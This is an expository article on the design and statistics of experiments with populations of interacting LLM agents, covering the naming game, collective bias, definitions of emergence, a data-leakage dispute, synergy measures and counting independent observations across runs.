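# Experiments on populations of interacting LLM agents: design, measurement and containment

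## What a study of an agent population consists of

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text by predicting one piece at a time. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop with instructions, a memory and a set of actions, so its actions at one step change its input at the next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model plus a harness, the ordinary code that writes the prompts, reads the answers and keeps the records. Since 2023, researchers have had these agents interact, sometimes two dozen and sometimes thousands of them, to see what the group does. A population is the set of agents that can affect one another, and a run is one complete execution of the experiment.

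Researchers need to study groups of agents directly because the behavior of a single agent doesn't reliably predict what many will do together. For example, a model that shows no preference between two options when tested alone can produce groups that favor one of them.

### The parts of an experiment

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) has language models play the naming game, one of the smallest designs in the field. A program repeatedly draws two agents at random, and each picks a letter from a list. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. The game is simple enough to show every part that a study of an agent population has to specify.

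| Part | What the researcher decides | In the naming game |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which language model drives each agent | 24 copies of one model |
| Instructions | The standing text each agent reads | The points, and the aim of a high score for oneself |
| Memory | What carries over from earlier steps | The last five encounters |
| Actions | What an agent can do | Pick one of ten letters |
| Environment | What exists besides the agents | Only the program that keeps score |
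| Interaction rule | Who meets whom, what they exchange, what they see | Random pairs; each agent learns the other's letter afterwards |
| Stopping rule | When a run ends | Lasting agreement, or a time limit |
| Outcome measure | What the researcher counts | The share of matches, and the letter the group settles on |

The supplement to the preprint *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) gives the agents' full prompt, which describes a 100-round partnership game between Player 1 and Player 2 and asks which letter Player 1 should pick. In fact, there is no fixed Player 2. In a group of 24, an agent has a one in 23 chance of meeting the same partner in its next encounter, so its record of "Player 2" over five rounds usually mixes the choices of four or five different agents. The researchers did this deliberately. Their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are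 observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) confirms that the prompt rewards agreement within the pair and leaves open whether there is a population, so agents are given no reason to care what the other 22 are doing.

The program shuffles the list of letters every time because models can favour whichever comes first. It also adds up the points for the agent, since language models of that generation were bad at arithmetic. The answer format puts the letter before the reason so that writing the reason cannot influence the choice. In quizzes on the rules, the order of past events and the scores, the models' accuracy was nearly always above 80%. Even so, some agents treated their partner as an opponent and accepted a loss to reduce the partner's score, although the two players' interests in the game coincide completely.

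The exact figures for the stopping rule come from the tests with a committed minority, a share of agents that stick to one choice whatever the others do. The researchers count a settled group as having switched once 95% of the last 3N encounters match, where N is the number of agents, so a group of 24 is judged on its last 72 encounters. For most of the models, the switch must also happen within 30 population rounds, a unit of time that grows with the size of the group.

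### Four encounters by hand

The game is easiest to follow with only two letters, Q and M. For this version, Ashery and colleagues measured how often one model, Llama 3.1 70B, picks each letter given each possible early memory, so a reader can play the first few moves on paper.

Agents 1 and 2 meet first. Both have empty memories, and an agent with an empty memory picks Q 49.2% of the time and M 50.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Suppose agent 1 picks Q and agent 2 picks M. Each loses 50 points. Agent 1 now has a record of playing Q and seeing M, and agent 2 has a record of playing M and seeing Q.

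Agents 3 and 4 meet next, also with empty memories. Suppose both pick M. Each gains 100 points.

Now the program pairs agent 1 with agent 3. Agent 1 has failed with Q against an M, so it picks M with a probability of 95.1%. Agent 3 has just succeeded with M and repeats it with a probability of 99.0%. The chance that both pick M is about 94%, so we assume they do. Agent 1 now has 50 points and agent 3 has 200.

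The remaining pair is agents 2 and 4. Agent 2 began with M and failed, so it now picks Q with a probability of 99.5%, while agent 4 picks M again with a probability of 99.0%. They almost certainly fail to match, which gives agent 2 a second failure because it dropped the letter its new partner was using.

In their next encounter, agents 1 and 3 would pick M almost every time, agent 2 would pick it 84.8% of the time, and agent 4, because of its last encounter, only 15.9%. The average leaning towards M has risen from 51% to 75% in four encounters, although every agent was responding only to its own record. If agents 3 and 4 had both happened to pick Q, the group would have started moving towards Q instead. From an agent's sixth encounter onwards, the oldest record drops out of its memory, so an agent that matches on M five times in a row has no record that Q was ever used. Full groups of 24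 do reach complete agreement.

The length of the agents' memory can decide the result. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) describes agents, run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, that move about a plane and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. In this game each player does better by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. As the researchers lengthened the memory, stable clusters of cooperators gave way to clusters that formed and collapsed in cycles, and then to scattered defection. Even a minimal memory cut cooperation drastically. The agents' written reasoning suggests that this happened because the model interpreted longer records more negatively. A finding that LLM agents cooperate or defect therefore means little without the memory setting.

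### From Sugarscape to simulated towns

Simulated populations are much older than language models. *Growing Artificial Societies* (Epstein and Axtell, 1996) presented Sugarscape, a simulation of agents living on a landscape of sugar, as "bottom up" social science. Each agent goes to the richest spot within its range of vision and eats the sugar there. Moving burns sugar, and an agent that runs out dies. Adding seasons led the agents to migrate, and adding spice as a second good and allowing trade produced a market.

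The naming game belongs to the same tradition, and its original form shows how simple agents used to be. Each agent has only a list of words and a few rules for using it. The speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer knows the word, both agents delete all other words from their lists. If not, the hearer adds it.

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) brought language models into this line of work. It placed 25 agents, each with a one-paragraph identity, in a small simulated town called Smallville for two game days. Every agent kept a running record of its experiences in plain English. The harness retrieved entries by relevance, recency and importance, and the model used them to draw broader conclusions and plan the day. At the start, one agent, Isabella, wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party, and another, Sam, was running for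 mayor. Two days later, 13 agents knew of the party and eight knew of Sam's candidacy. Five of the 12 agents who had received Isabella's invitation came to the party.

Measuring outcomes took more design in Smallville than in the naming game, because a conversation can't be scored as a match or a mismatch. Park and colleagues interviewed every agent, then searched its memory for the dialogue in which it had learned the news, to rule out invented answers. They also measured network density, the share of possible pairs of agents who knew of each other. It rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs among 25 agents.

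A year later *Project Sid* (2024), from the developer Altera, moved the agents into the video game Minecraft, where they could gather, build, trade and talk. Its smaller experiments used about 30 agents for 20 minutes. The developers also tried more than 1,000, but the game server could not keep up and agents intermittently stopped responding, so the large-scale findings come from one run with 500. In that run, 20 agents were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, with strong instructions to convert the others. The researchers counted an agent as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both numbers were still rising after two hours, so the final count depends heavily on when the researchers ended the run. The counts could also include agents that were making fun of the priests or, in the case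 of "pasta", just talking about food.

Populations have since grown larger, though their sizes are hard to compare. Van Duijn and colleagues describe AgentSociety, a simulated city with over 10,000 agents, and OASIS, a simulated social network with up to a million. Many OASIS agents are idle at any moment, and some of their actions don't involve a call to a language model. Other current platforms run fewer agents for longer. Emergence World puts ten agents in a town for 15 days, with three kinds of memory and more than 120 tools for actions ranging from voting to arson. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) describe it in *Guardrails Between Agents* and rebuilt it for their own experiments. In most of these designs the researcher fixes the number of agents at the start. If an agent's action can add another agent to the population, the interaction rule must also specify who may create whom.

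### What language models added, and what they took away

LLM agents have the advantage of general knowledge about the world, whereas Sugarscape agents have information only about sugar. Nobody had to tell the agents of Smallville what a party is, that guests need invitations or that a café might need decorating. Park and colleagues gave one agent the idea of throwing a party, and they point out that a conventional game would have needed hand-written scripts for tens of characters to stage the same event. LLM agents can also gossip, bargain and misunderstand each other in ordinary language, and researchers can read the transcripts.

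The agents' knowledge from training also appears where experimenters don't want it. One Smallville resident described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*. That error is easy to spot, but it is much harder to tell whether a village of agents has worked out a division of labour or is repeating one from the training text. *Project Sid* acknowledges that its agents cannot show how institutions such as democracy or money arise from nothing.

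The larger loss is transparent rules. Epstein (1999) argued in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* that every run of a rule-based model amounts to a logical deduction of the outcome from the rules and the starting state. This holds even for models that involve chance, because a computer generates random numbers by a deterministic procedure. If a few agents accumulate most of the wealth in Sugarscape, a patient reader can trace the reason through the code.

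An LLM agent's behavior isn't set out in code that researchers can read. In the two-letter game, the model keeps a letter after a match 99.4% of the time and switches after a mismatch 97.3% of the time. This looks like a rule, but it isn't in the prompt, so Ashery and colleagues had to discover it by putting the model in the same situation many times, 10,000 for the empty memory alone. The result covers one model, two letters and the first three encounters. A full memory of five encounters can take 1,024 forms with two letters and ten billion with ten. Later work, such as *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), treats each agent as a memory state with measured chances of moving to another, which recovers something like a rulebook for small versions of the game. Nobody has anything comparable for a town with 120 tools, so researchers have to run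 the experiment many times and compare the results.

### Three aims that need different evidence

Researchers build agent populations to simulate people, to learn how AI systems behave in groups, or to get work done. Experiments with different aims can look identical, and much confusion comes from using evidence gathered for one aim to support conclusions about another.

A simulation of people has to match the people it simulates. Epstein describes a good example from before language models, a model of the Anasazi households in an Arizona valley between the years 800 and 1300. Its results could be checked against the archaeological record, and they matched only partly. The simulated population followed the main turning points, including a crash around 1300, but it was generally too large and never vanished as the real one did. This mismatch suggested that the environment alone did not drive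 the Anasazi out.

Smallville had no such target. Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rank interview answers by believability, and the agents' answers ranked above those of crowdworkers playing the same characters. This is sound evidence of believability, which is what Park and colleagues wanted to measure. It is very weak evidence of how fast an invitation would spread through a real town of 25, especially as they noticed that their agents were unusually polite and cooperative, probably because of the model's training. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend using simulations of this kind as a source of hypotheses and a pre-test, followed by field experiments.

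If the aim is to learn about AI systems, the agents themselves are the subject, and the study needs no human data. Ashery and colleagues say explicitly that their agents do not stand in for people. Their claims require comparing one agent alone with many together, doing enough runs to distinguish a pattern from chance, and testing more than one model. Research on humans can still suggest what to test. Hyland-Wood and colleagues took from criminology the idea that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, then tested whether it holds for agents.

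Teams of agents that write software or diagnose patients face a more practical test, which is whether their work is better than what one agent would have produced for the same money. How lifelike their conversation is doesn't matter for this test. If five agents beat a single query, the reason may be that they used five times as much computation. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore ask for strong single-agent baselines, equal computing budgets, and reruns with parts of the team structure removed.

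The value of an observation depends on the aim of the study. Suppose groups of agents drift towards the letter M for reasons peculiar to one language model. This is a discovery for a researcher studying AI systems, but a problem for one using the agents as a stand-in for human society. The operator of a working team may not care which letter the agents use, as long as they all use the same one.

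## When a group pattern counts as emergent

An emergent pattern is group-wide order that arises from local interactions, with no central instruction to produce it. If all 24 agents in the naming game end up using the same letter, their agreement fits this definition, because nobody told them to agree and no agent could see the whole group. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* uses this definition and describes it as strict. By this definition, an experiment can't test for emergence if it rewards agents for group-wide agreement or shows them what everyone else is choosing.

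A sum of individual preferences is one of several things that can look like emergence. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, their groups settled on A, but agents with empty memories already picked A far more often than any other letter, so a poll of separate agents would have predicted the result. The apparent order on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, may have a similar explanation, since an average can be stable without any agent influencing another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the average content of posts there stabilised quickly, although the agents ignored feedback and did not react to the agents they interacted with.

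An outcome can also be written into the rules. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a set of standards for simulated societies, criticises experimenters who told their agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias". If those agents then dismiss contrary evidence, the experiment has measured how well the model follows instructions. The harness can cause the same problem, for example if its code deletes every option except one.

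Finally, the agents may be recalling the outcome. Language models are trained on a great deal of social science, including studies in which similar groups reach agreement. Agents that reproduce a known result may leave the same transcript as agents that reach it through interaction, so recall is the hardest of these explanations to exclude.

A single experiment can contain both emergent and non-emergent features. In the groups that settled on A, the agreement may be emergent even though the choice of letter was not.

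### Agreement and collective bias

For *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the naming game with four models: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters reached consensus with every model, and all except the Llama 2 groups did so by population round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents reached consensus in a similar number of population rounds. Groups choosing from all 26 letters also reached consensus.

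Some letters became the convention much more often than others, although any letter would have worked equally well. To test whether the agents' own preferences explained this, the researchers limited the choice to Q and M. They sampled the choices of agents with empty memories, 5,000 times for Llama 3 and 10,000 times for each other model, and then ran 40 groups per model.

| Model | How often an agent with an empty memory picks M | Groups that settled on M |
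|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the single-agent percentages differs significantly from 50%. On their own, Llama 3 agents picked M slightly less often than Q, yet all 40 of their groups settled on M. This is collective bias, an imbalance in what groups settle on that arises from interaction. Claude's groups split 26 to 14. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so these runs don't establish a collective bias for Claude. The result also depends on the letters used. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, F won 24 of 40 runs, which is well within chance.

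The bias comes from how the models respond to past encounters. Llama 3.1 is still balanced after one encounter, but after two it treats the letters differently. An agent that has failed with M and then with Q goes back to M 84.8% of the time, while one that has failed with Q and then with M goes back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely records at this stage, the chance of picking M is 56.3%. From then on, agents are more likely to succeed with M than with Q, and each success makes them more likely to use M again.

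Training models to follow instructions does not seem to be the cause. The supplement to *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* reports the same test on a version of Llama 3.1 without that training, using two random strings instead of letters. The model chose one string 50.6% of the time with an empty memory and 63.0% after one encounter.

Later experiments used words that carry social meaning. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* covers eleven word pairs and four models, with 1,000 simulated runs for each combination. Interaction could strengthen or reverse the agents' initial preference, or create one where there had been none. In one reversal, Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay" when alone, but groups of 24 mostly settled on "gay". With "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically,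 yet Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her" while GPT and Llama groups converged on "his".

Showing that groups are more lopsided than individuals isn't enough, because the old rule-based naming game also turns a slight fixed preference into consensus on the favoured word. The researchers therefore compared their groups with a rule-based version whose agents had the same initial preference and never changed it. Phi groups came closest to this baseline but still departed strongly from it for five of the eleven pairs. Reversals are the clearest evidence, since adding up or magnifying a preference cannot turn it into its opposite.

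### Does emergence have to be unpredictable?

An agent's choice with an empty memory is only a small part of its behaviour, so researchers can also show a single agent the situations it would meet in a group and record what it does. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, did this for networks of 1,000 agents, where each agent decides whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it follows have already shared it. They asked the model for this decision 200 times for every combination of post, number of accounts followed and number that had shared the post.

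With these measurements, a standard theory of how behaviour spreads through networks predicted how far posts travelled in the full simulations and how many initial sharers a post needed to take off. The predictions failed when Baumann and Starnini ignored the number of accounts an agent followed. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while one that saw the same fraction, 20 of 100, share it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

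Whether such a cascade is emergent depends on the definition. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) calls a phenomenon emergent if analysing agents or their environment in isolation can't fully explain it. It's unclear whether an agent that reads a description of a crowd is being analysed in isolation. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) describes a popular weaker notion from the philosopher Mark Bedau, under which a property is emergent if the only way to derive it is to simulate the whole system.

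Under the definition at the start of this section, whether a pattern is emergent depends only on where it comes from. A cascade counts because agents respond to each other's sharing, even if someone who has measured all the responses can predict it. This seems preferable, because otherwise a pattern would stop being emergent as soon as someone found a better way to calculate it. It does mean that "the agents were unbiased alone" describes only agents that have not yet interacted. An agent with no initial preference can still respond unevenly to what happens next.

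### The data-leakage dispute

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, deny that the naming game experiment shows conventions arising spontaneously. They first point to the update rule in the experiment's code, which makes agents that match discard all their other words, as in the classic game. A word that has succeeded once is then more likely to succeed again, so they consider it trivial that agents keep choosing it.

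Barrie and Törnberg's main argument is that the models have probably been trained on research about coordination games, in which players benefit from making the same choice. A model that recognises the game may have already learned that repeating a successful choice is sensible and that players end up agreeing. Agents acting on this training would behave just like agents forming a convention for themselves. Barrie and Törnberg therefore conclude that the observed agreement is not enough to distinguish emergence from recall.

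Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognise the game by describing it to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge "globally". GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the researchers checked its classifications by hand. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were worse at predicting convergence, though many managed it. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the options would help, because models could still recognise the game's structure.

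Ashery and colleagues responded by giving eight models the same description, five times each, and asking whether the opponent was a single player or a whole population. The models always answered that it was a single player. Most of the answers that Barrie and Törnberg had collected also treated the game as a two-player game, so "global" convergence meant that the two players would agree.

The difference matters because good advice for two players can be bad for a group. According to GPT-4.1, rational players would stick with their first successful choice. If agents 1 and 2 stuck with Q while agents 3 and 4 stuck with M, every later meeting between members of different pairs would fail. The reply therefore argues that this strategy would make it harder for the whole group to agree.

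A more flexible strategy doesn't solve the problem either. If every agent keeps its letter after a match and adopts its partner's letter after a mismatch, which is roughly what Llama 3.1 does after its first encounter, then an agent with Q and an agent with M swap letters when they meet. The number of agents with each letter never changes, so a group that starts with 12 of each will still have 12 of each after a million encounters. Real groups can agree only because their agents depart from this rule, as they do after failing with both letters, a case that the advice to repeat what worked does not cover.

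Recall also doesn't explain which letter wins, since nothing in the theory of coordination games favours M over Q. The update rule doesn't explain it either, because it treats the two letters alike. When the researchers started Llama 3.1 groups with every agent using Q successfully, the groups abandoned Q and moved to M without outside pressure, which went against the models' own advice. In other groups, a committed minority could overturn an established letter.

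Barrie and Törnberg show that the models recognise the type of game. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that the agents have invented a convention, and even weaker evidence of how people form conventions. But a model that can describe a game when asked does not necessarily use that knowledge when it plays. Ashery and colleagues show that the advice the models recall cannot explain the group-wide agreement or the collective bias. However, they go too far when they suggest that the models do not rely on prior information at all. The models may have learned in training to treat the prompt as a two-player coordination game and to repeat successful choices.

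In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulations using a table of measured probabilities closely matched those using the live model. The table has no information about how such games usually end, so consensus can arise without an expectation of it. Recall could still have influenced the individual probabilities in the table.

A decisive experiment would compare two models trained identically, except that one never received any text about coordination games or conventions. Researchers would measure both models' responses to every memory and then run groups of each. If the responses were the same, recall of that research would not explain them. If the model without the research did not repeat successful choices, Barrie and Törnberg would be right about where that habit comes from. They think the problem can't be solved without strict control over the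 training data, which commercial models don't offer. The answer matters most for simulations of people. It matters less to someone deploying these agents, because a group that favours one option has the same practical effect wherever the agents' habits came from.

### Comparing the group with isolated agents

Most experiments have no table of probabilities or theoretical baseline, so researchers need other ways to show that interaction matters. The simplest is to run the same agents alone. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) had seven different language models discuss a project, usually the development of a food delivery app, in a group chat. Two other models labelled each message for behaviours such as leading or agreeing. In the groups, 64.3% of messages showed at least one of these behaviours, compared with 4.2% when each agent worked alone.

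This gap is less informative than it looks. Four of the five behaviours disappeared in isolation, but an agent with nobody to talk to can hardly agree with anyone or lead a discussion. The fifth, technical content, is more informative because an agent can discuss software design alone, and it fell from 39% of messages to 4%. A good isolated control has to leave the agent able to do what the researcher is measuring.

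Such a control could also improve the naming game experiment. An agent could play against a partner that picks Q or M by coin flip, for as many encounters as a group member would have. Any drift towards M would then come from how the agent responds to records, without a group to reinforce it. The 56.3% figure is a rough estimate of that drift after two encounters, and the 40 wins out of 40 show how much further the group drifts.

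### Comparing the group with a shuffled copy

Another method keeps the group's data but shuffles it to break the connections between agents. If a statistic is just as high after the shuffle, those connections did not produce it.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, used this approach to study which agents become regular contacts. They ran the same world of 50 agents ten times and counted a pair as lasting if the two were in contact for at least seven consecutive hours. Some of the same pairs formed in several runs. The researchers then shuffled the pairs while keeping each agent's number of lasting partners fixed. The real pairs recurred more often than the shuffled ones, so the recurrence was not simply due to a few very sociable agents appearing in many pairs.

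The result shows that the particular combination of agents matters, not just how sociable each one is. Similarity in the emotions and traits that two agents expressed at first contact predicted the pairs, but similarity in personality did not. However, the pairs recurred more often than in the shuffled data only in the main setup, not when the researchers changed the model or the set of personas.

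### Does the whole predict more than its parts?

A more general test uses information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Rosas and colleagues developed a formal theory of emergence from it, which includes a practical score:

*score = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)]*

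Here V is a measure of the whole group, X₁ to Xₙ are the states of the individual agents, and I is mutual information. If the score is positive, the group's present state gives more information about its future than the individual agents' states do when their separate contributions are added together. In this theory, *synergy* is information available only from several parts jointly, and *redundancy* is information that each part supplies separately.

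As an example, two agents choose Q or M in every round, and V is the number that choose M (0, 1 or 2). Each agent's choices look like coin flips, but if the two match in one round, they match in the next, and if they differ, they differ again. Knowing V in one round therefore reveals whether V will be 1 in the next, which is one bit of information. Knowing either agent's choice alone gives no information about the next V, because the other agent was equally likely to have matched or differed, so the score is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1.

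Now suppose the two agents have settled on a convention, Q in half of all runs and M in the other half. The present V again predicts the next V perfectly, which provides one bit of information across the runs. But either agent's letter alone is now enough to make the same prediction.

| Behaviour of the two agents | Information from the whole | Information from each agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
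| Independent coin flips | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Always keep matching or keep differing | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Follow that rule nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0 and 0 | 0.53 |
| Always use one shared letter | 1 | 1 and 1 | −1 |

The last row conflicts with the definition of emergence as order from local interactions, because a shared convention is the standard example under that definition but gets the lowest score in the table. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that synergy should be the criterion for every claim of emergence in AI. They accept that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information. Their criterion suits groups whose members do complementary things, such as a team with a division of labour. For a convention, the history of how it formed matters more, and a test applied only after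 everyone has agreed cannot reveal that history.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent proposed a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents react in the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they need to respond differently from one another. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 with personas, and 200 with personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

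He compared the scores with two kinds of shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. The other shifted the agents' sequences of guesses in time, which kept each agent's own behaviour but broke the alignment between agents.

The evidence of synergy is statistically strong for all the groups combined but weak for any single group. On the practical score, only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The finding depends on combining the p-values of all the groups, which gave a highly significant result, and on versions of the score corrected for small samples, which were above zero in all three conditions. Only the groups told to think about others settled into stable collective behaviour, but their success rate did not differ significantly from that of the other groups. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success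 by itself, but groups with more of both did better.

Researchers also have to make many choices when using these measures. Riedl had to reduce each agent's behaviour to two levels, high or low, because short runs contain too little data for finer distinctions and small samples inflate information scores. One of his main measures covers only pairs of agents, so it misses synergy that requires three or more. Riedl and Rosas add that the theory doesn't specify what counts as a part, which group signal to predict or how far ahead to predict it. A negative score doesn't rule out synergy either, because redundancy can outweigh it. In a group of ten, information that every agent shares is added to the score once and subtracted ten times.

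## What counts as one independent observation

The naming game with Claude provides 40 independent observations, one for each group. The 24 agents in a group settled on their letter together, so anyone who knows one agent's final letter also knows the other 23, and larger groups would not have added any observations. The groups split 26 to 14 between M and Q, which could be chance. Counting agents instead would wrongly treat the result as 960 independent observations, split 624 to 336. In 960 tosses, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven less than once in a billion billion attempts.

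### Agents, runs and models

Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for counting repeated measurements of one unit as independent observations. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives the example of a researcher who tests whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice by weighing the brains of one male and one female five times each. This produces ten measurements but from only one animal of each sex. The sample size is the number of units that the researcher independently assigns to a treatment, however many measurements each one provides, and these units must not influence each other. Agents that talk to each other do influence each other, so the smallest unit that counts as one observation is usually the run.

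The mistake is common even in fields with clear guidance. Lazic and colleagues checked 200 animal studies that treated the parents and measured the offspring. They found that 22% counted independent observations correctly, 46% did not, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

The right unit also depends on the claim. To show that outbred mice are smarter than inbred mice, a researcher needs several strains of each, because any two strains may differ for reasons unrelated to inbreeding. A thousand runs with one language model measure that model precisely, but they count as one case for a claim about language models in general, even if the copies never interact. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that fresh answers from one model may be independent draws from what that model tends to produce, but warns against treating them like answers from different people.

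### How many observations a run is worth

Agents in the same run are rarely as closely tied as they are after reaching a convention. For the cases in between, there is a formula from medical and educational trials that assign whole clinics or classrooms to a treatment:

*effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)*

Here n is the total number of agents, m is the number per run, and r is the correlation between agents in the same run, which equals the share of the total variation that lies between runs. If the m agents in a run were independent, the variance of their average would be 1/m of a single agent's variance. Correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)r, the denominator in the formula, because each agent shares variation with the m − 1 others.

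Suppose an experiment has 64 agents in eight runs of eight. If r is 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, and the 64 agents are worth about 14 independent observations. If r is 1, they are worth 8, one for each run. Dividing the same 64 agents into more and smaller runs helps considerably:

| Design | r = 0.05 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 runs of 16 agents | 36.6 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 8 runs of 8 agents | 47.4 | 14.2 | 8 |
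| 16 runs of 4 agents | 55.7 | 25.6 | 16 |

Adding agents to existing runs helps much less than adding runs. With eight runs and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 16, even with a million agents in each run. In large populations, even a correlation that looks negligible can matter a lot. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that with 1,000 observations per group, a correlation of 0.01 makes standard errors about 3.3 times as large. With that correlation, a run of 1,000 agents gives about as much information as 91 independent agents.

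A researcher with only one run can't use the formula, because estimating r requires comparing variation between runs with variation within them. We can't tell from the 500-agent run in *Project Sid*, for example, how many converts a second run would have produced.

Researchers also have to measure the correlation separately for each outcome. Agents that all choose the same letter might still explain their choice differently. If agents divide up a task, r can be negative, because each agent is less likely to take a role that another has taken.

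*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "effective sample size" differently, to measure how many agents' private information goes into a group's answer. If ten agents count equally, the figure is ten. If one agent accounts for half of the answer and the other nine share the rest equally, the figure is 3.6. In the paper's simplified model, when agents concentrate narrowly enough on the most influential source, the figure stays at 8 or below however large the group is. Such a group may give poor answers, but 30 separate runs of it are still 30 observations of how such groups behave.

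### Identical clones and 30 rounds of talk

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether copies of one model remain interchangeable after they have talked to each other. In each run, eight copies of Qwen3-122B with the same instructions and settings acted as a committee that had to divide a budget among five areas. The committee had $10 million for community grants in the Greenfield scenario and $5 million for a company's transition to AI in the Riverton scenario.

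In most conditions, each agent also received a private brief. For example, half of the Riverton agents read about efficiency and technology, and the other half read about training and support for workers. In the main condition, the agents belonged to two separate groups and talked in pairs within their group for 30 rounds, with six turns per conversation.

Every agent filled in an unrelated ten-question personality questionnaire before and after the budget task. The questionnaire gives a score from 1 to 5 for each of five traits, such as extraversion and openness. The researchers added up the absolute changes in each agent's five scores and averaged these sums over the eight agents, so each run provided one number.

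| Condition | Runs per scenario | Average shift in Greenfield | Average shift in Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs and conversation | 8 | 1.680 | 1.625 |
| Briefs and solo writing | 5 | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Briefs only | 5 | 0.763 | 0.713 |
| Conversation only | 5 | 2.413 | 1.363 |
| Neither | 3 | 1.188 | 0.979 |

Agents with briefs shifted more if they had talked, by 0.917 points in Greenfield (p = 0.0008) and 0.912 in Riverton (p = 0.0039). The difference is clear but small, about 0.18 points per trait.

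The agents that did nothing between the two questionnaires also changed their answers, because the model's output is partly random. Zheng and colleagues therefore questioned the saved agents again with this randomness turned off. The agents with only a brief then gave identical answers both times. Those that had talked still shifted, by 1.227 and 1.094, so randomness can't explain the result.

The choice of baseline matters more. Agents with a brief happened to answer more consistently than agents without one. Compared with agents that had neither a brief nor a conversation, agents with both shifted by only 0.492 and 0.646 more. The Riverton difference narrowly missed significance at the 0.05 level. This baseline is weak because it has only three runs per scenario.

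### How much of the shift was social?

In the solo condition, agents kept their briefs and memory but had no partners. Each round, they wrote down their reasoning about the budget, reconsidered it and stated their current view. The researchers used the same number of model calls as in the conversations but couldn't match the amount of text.

Agents that wrote alone shifted more than agents with only a brief, by 0.688 in Greenfield and 0.713 in Riverton, which is about three quarters of the effect of talking. The remaining difference between talking and writing alone was not statistically significant in either Greenfield (0.230, p = 0.143) or Riverton (0.200, p = 0.392). The experiment shows that 30 rounds of activity change a model's answers to unrelated questions, but not whether any of that change requires a partner.

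The title's claim about independence needs different evidence, because agents can all change without becoming more alike. Zheng and colleagues estimated the correlation between the shifts of agents in the same run. When agents had both briefs and conversation, it was −0.079 in Greenfield and 0.034 in Riverton. The highest value, 0.129, came from agents that read their briefs but never interacted, which suggests that so few runs give very rough estimates. On this measure, talking did not make the agents noticeably dependent on each other.

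Even so, Zheng and colleagues are right to count each run as one observation. Agents in a run share a history, and researchers can't know in advance how strongly this will correlate their results. Counting runs is safe whether the correlation is close to zero, as it was here, or equal to one, as when agents have settled on a convention.

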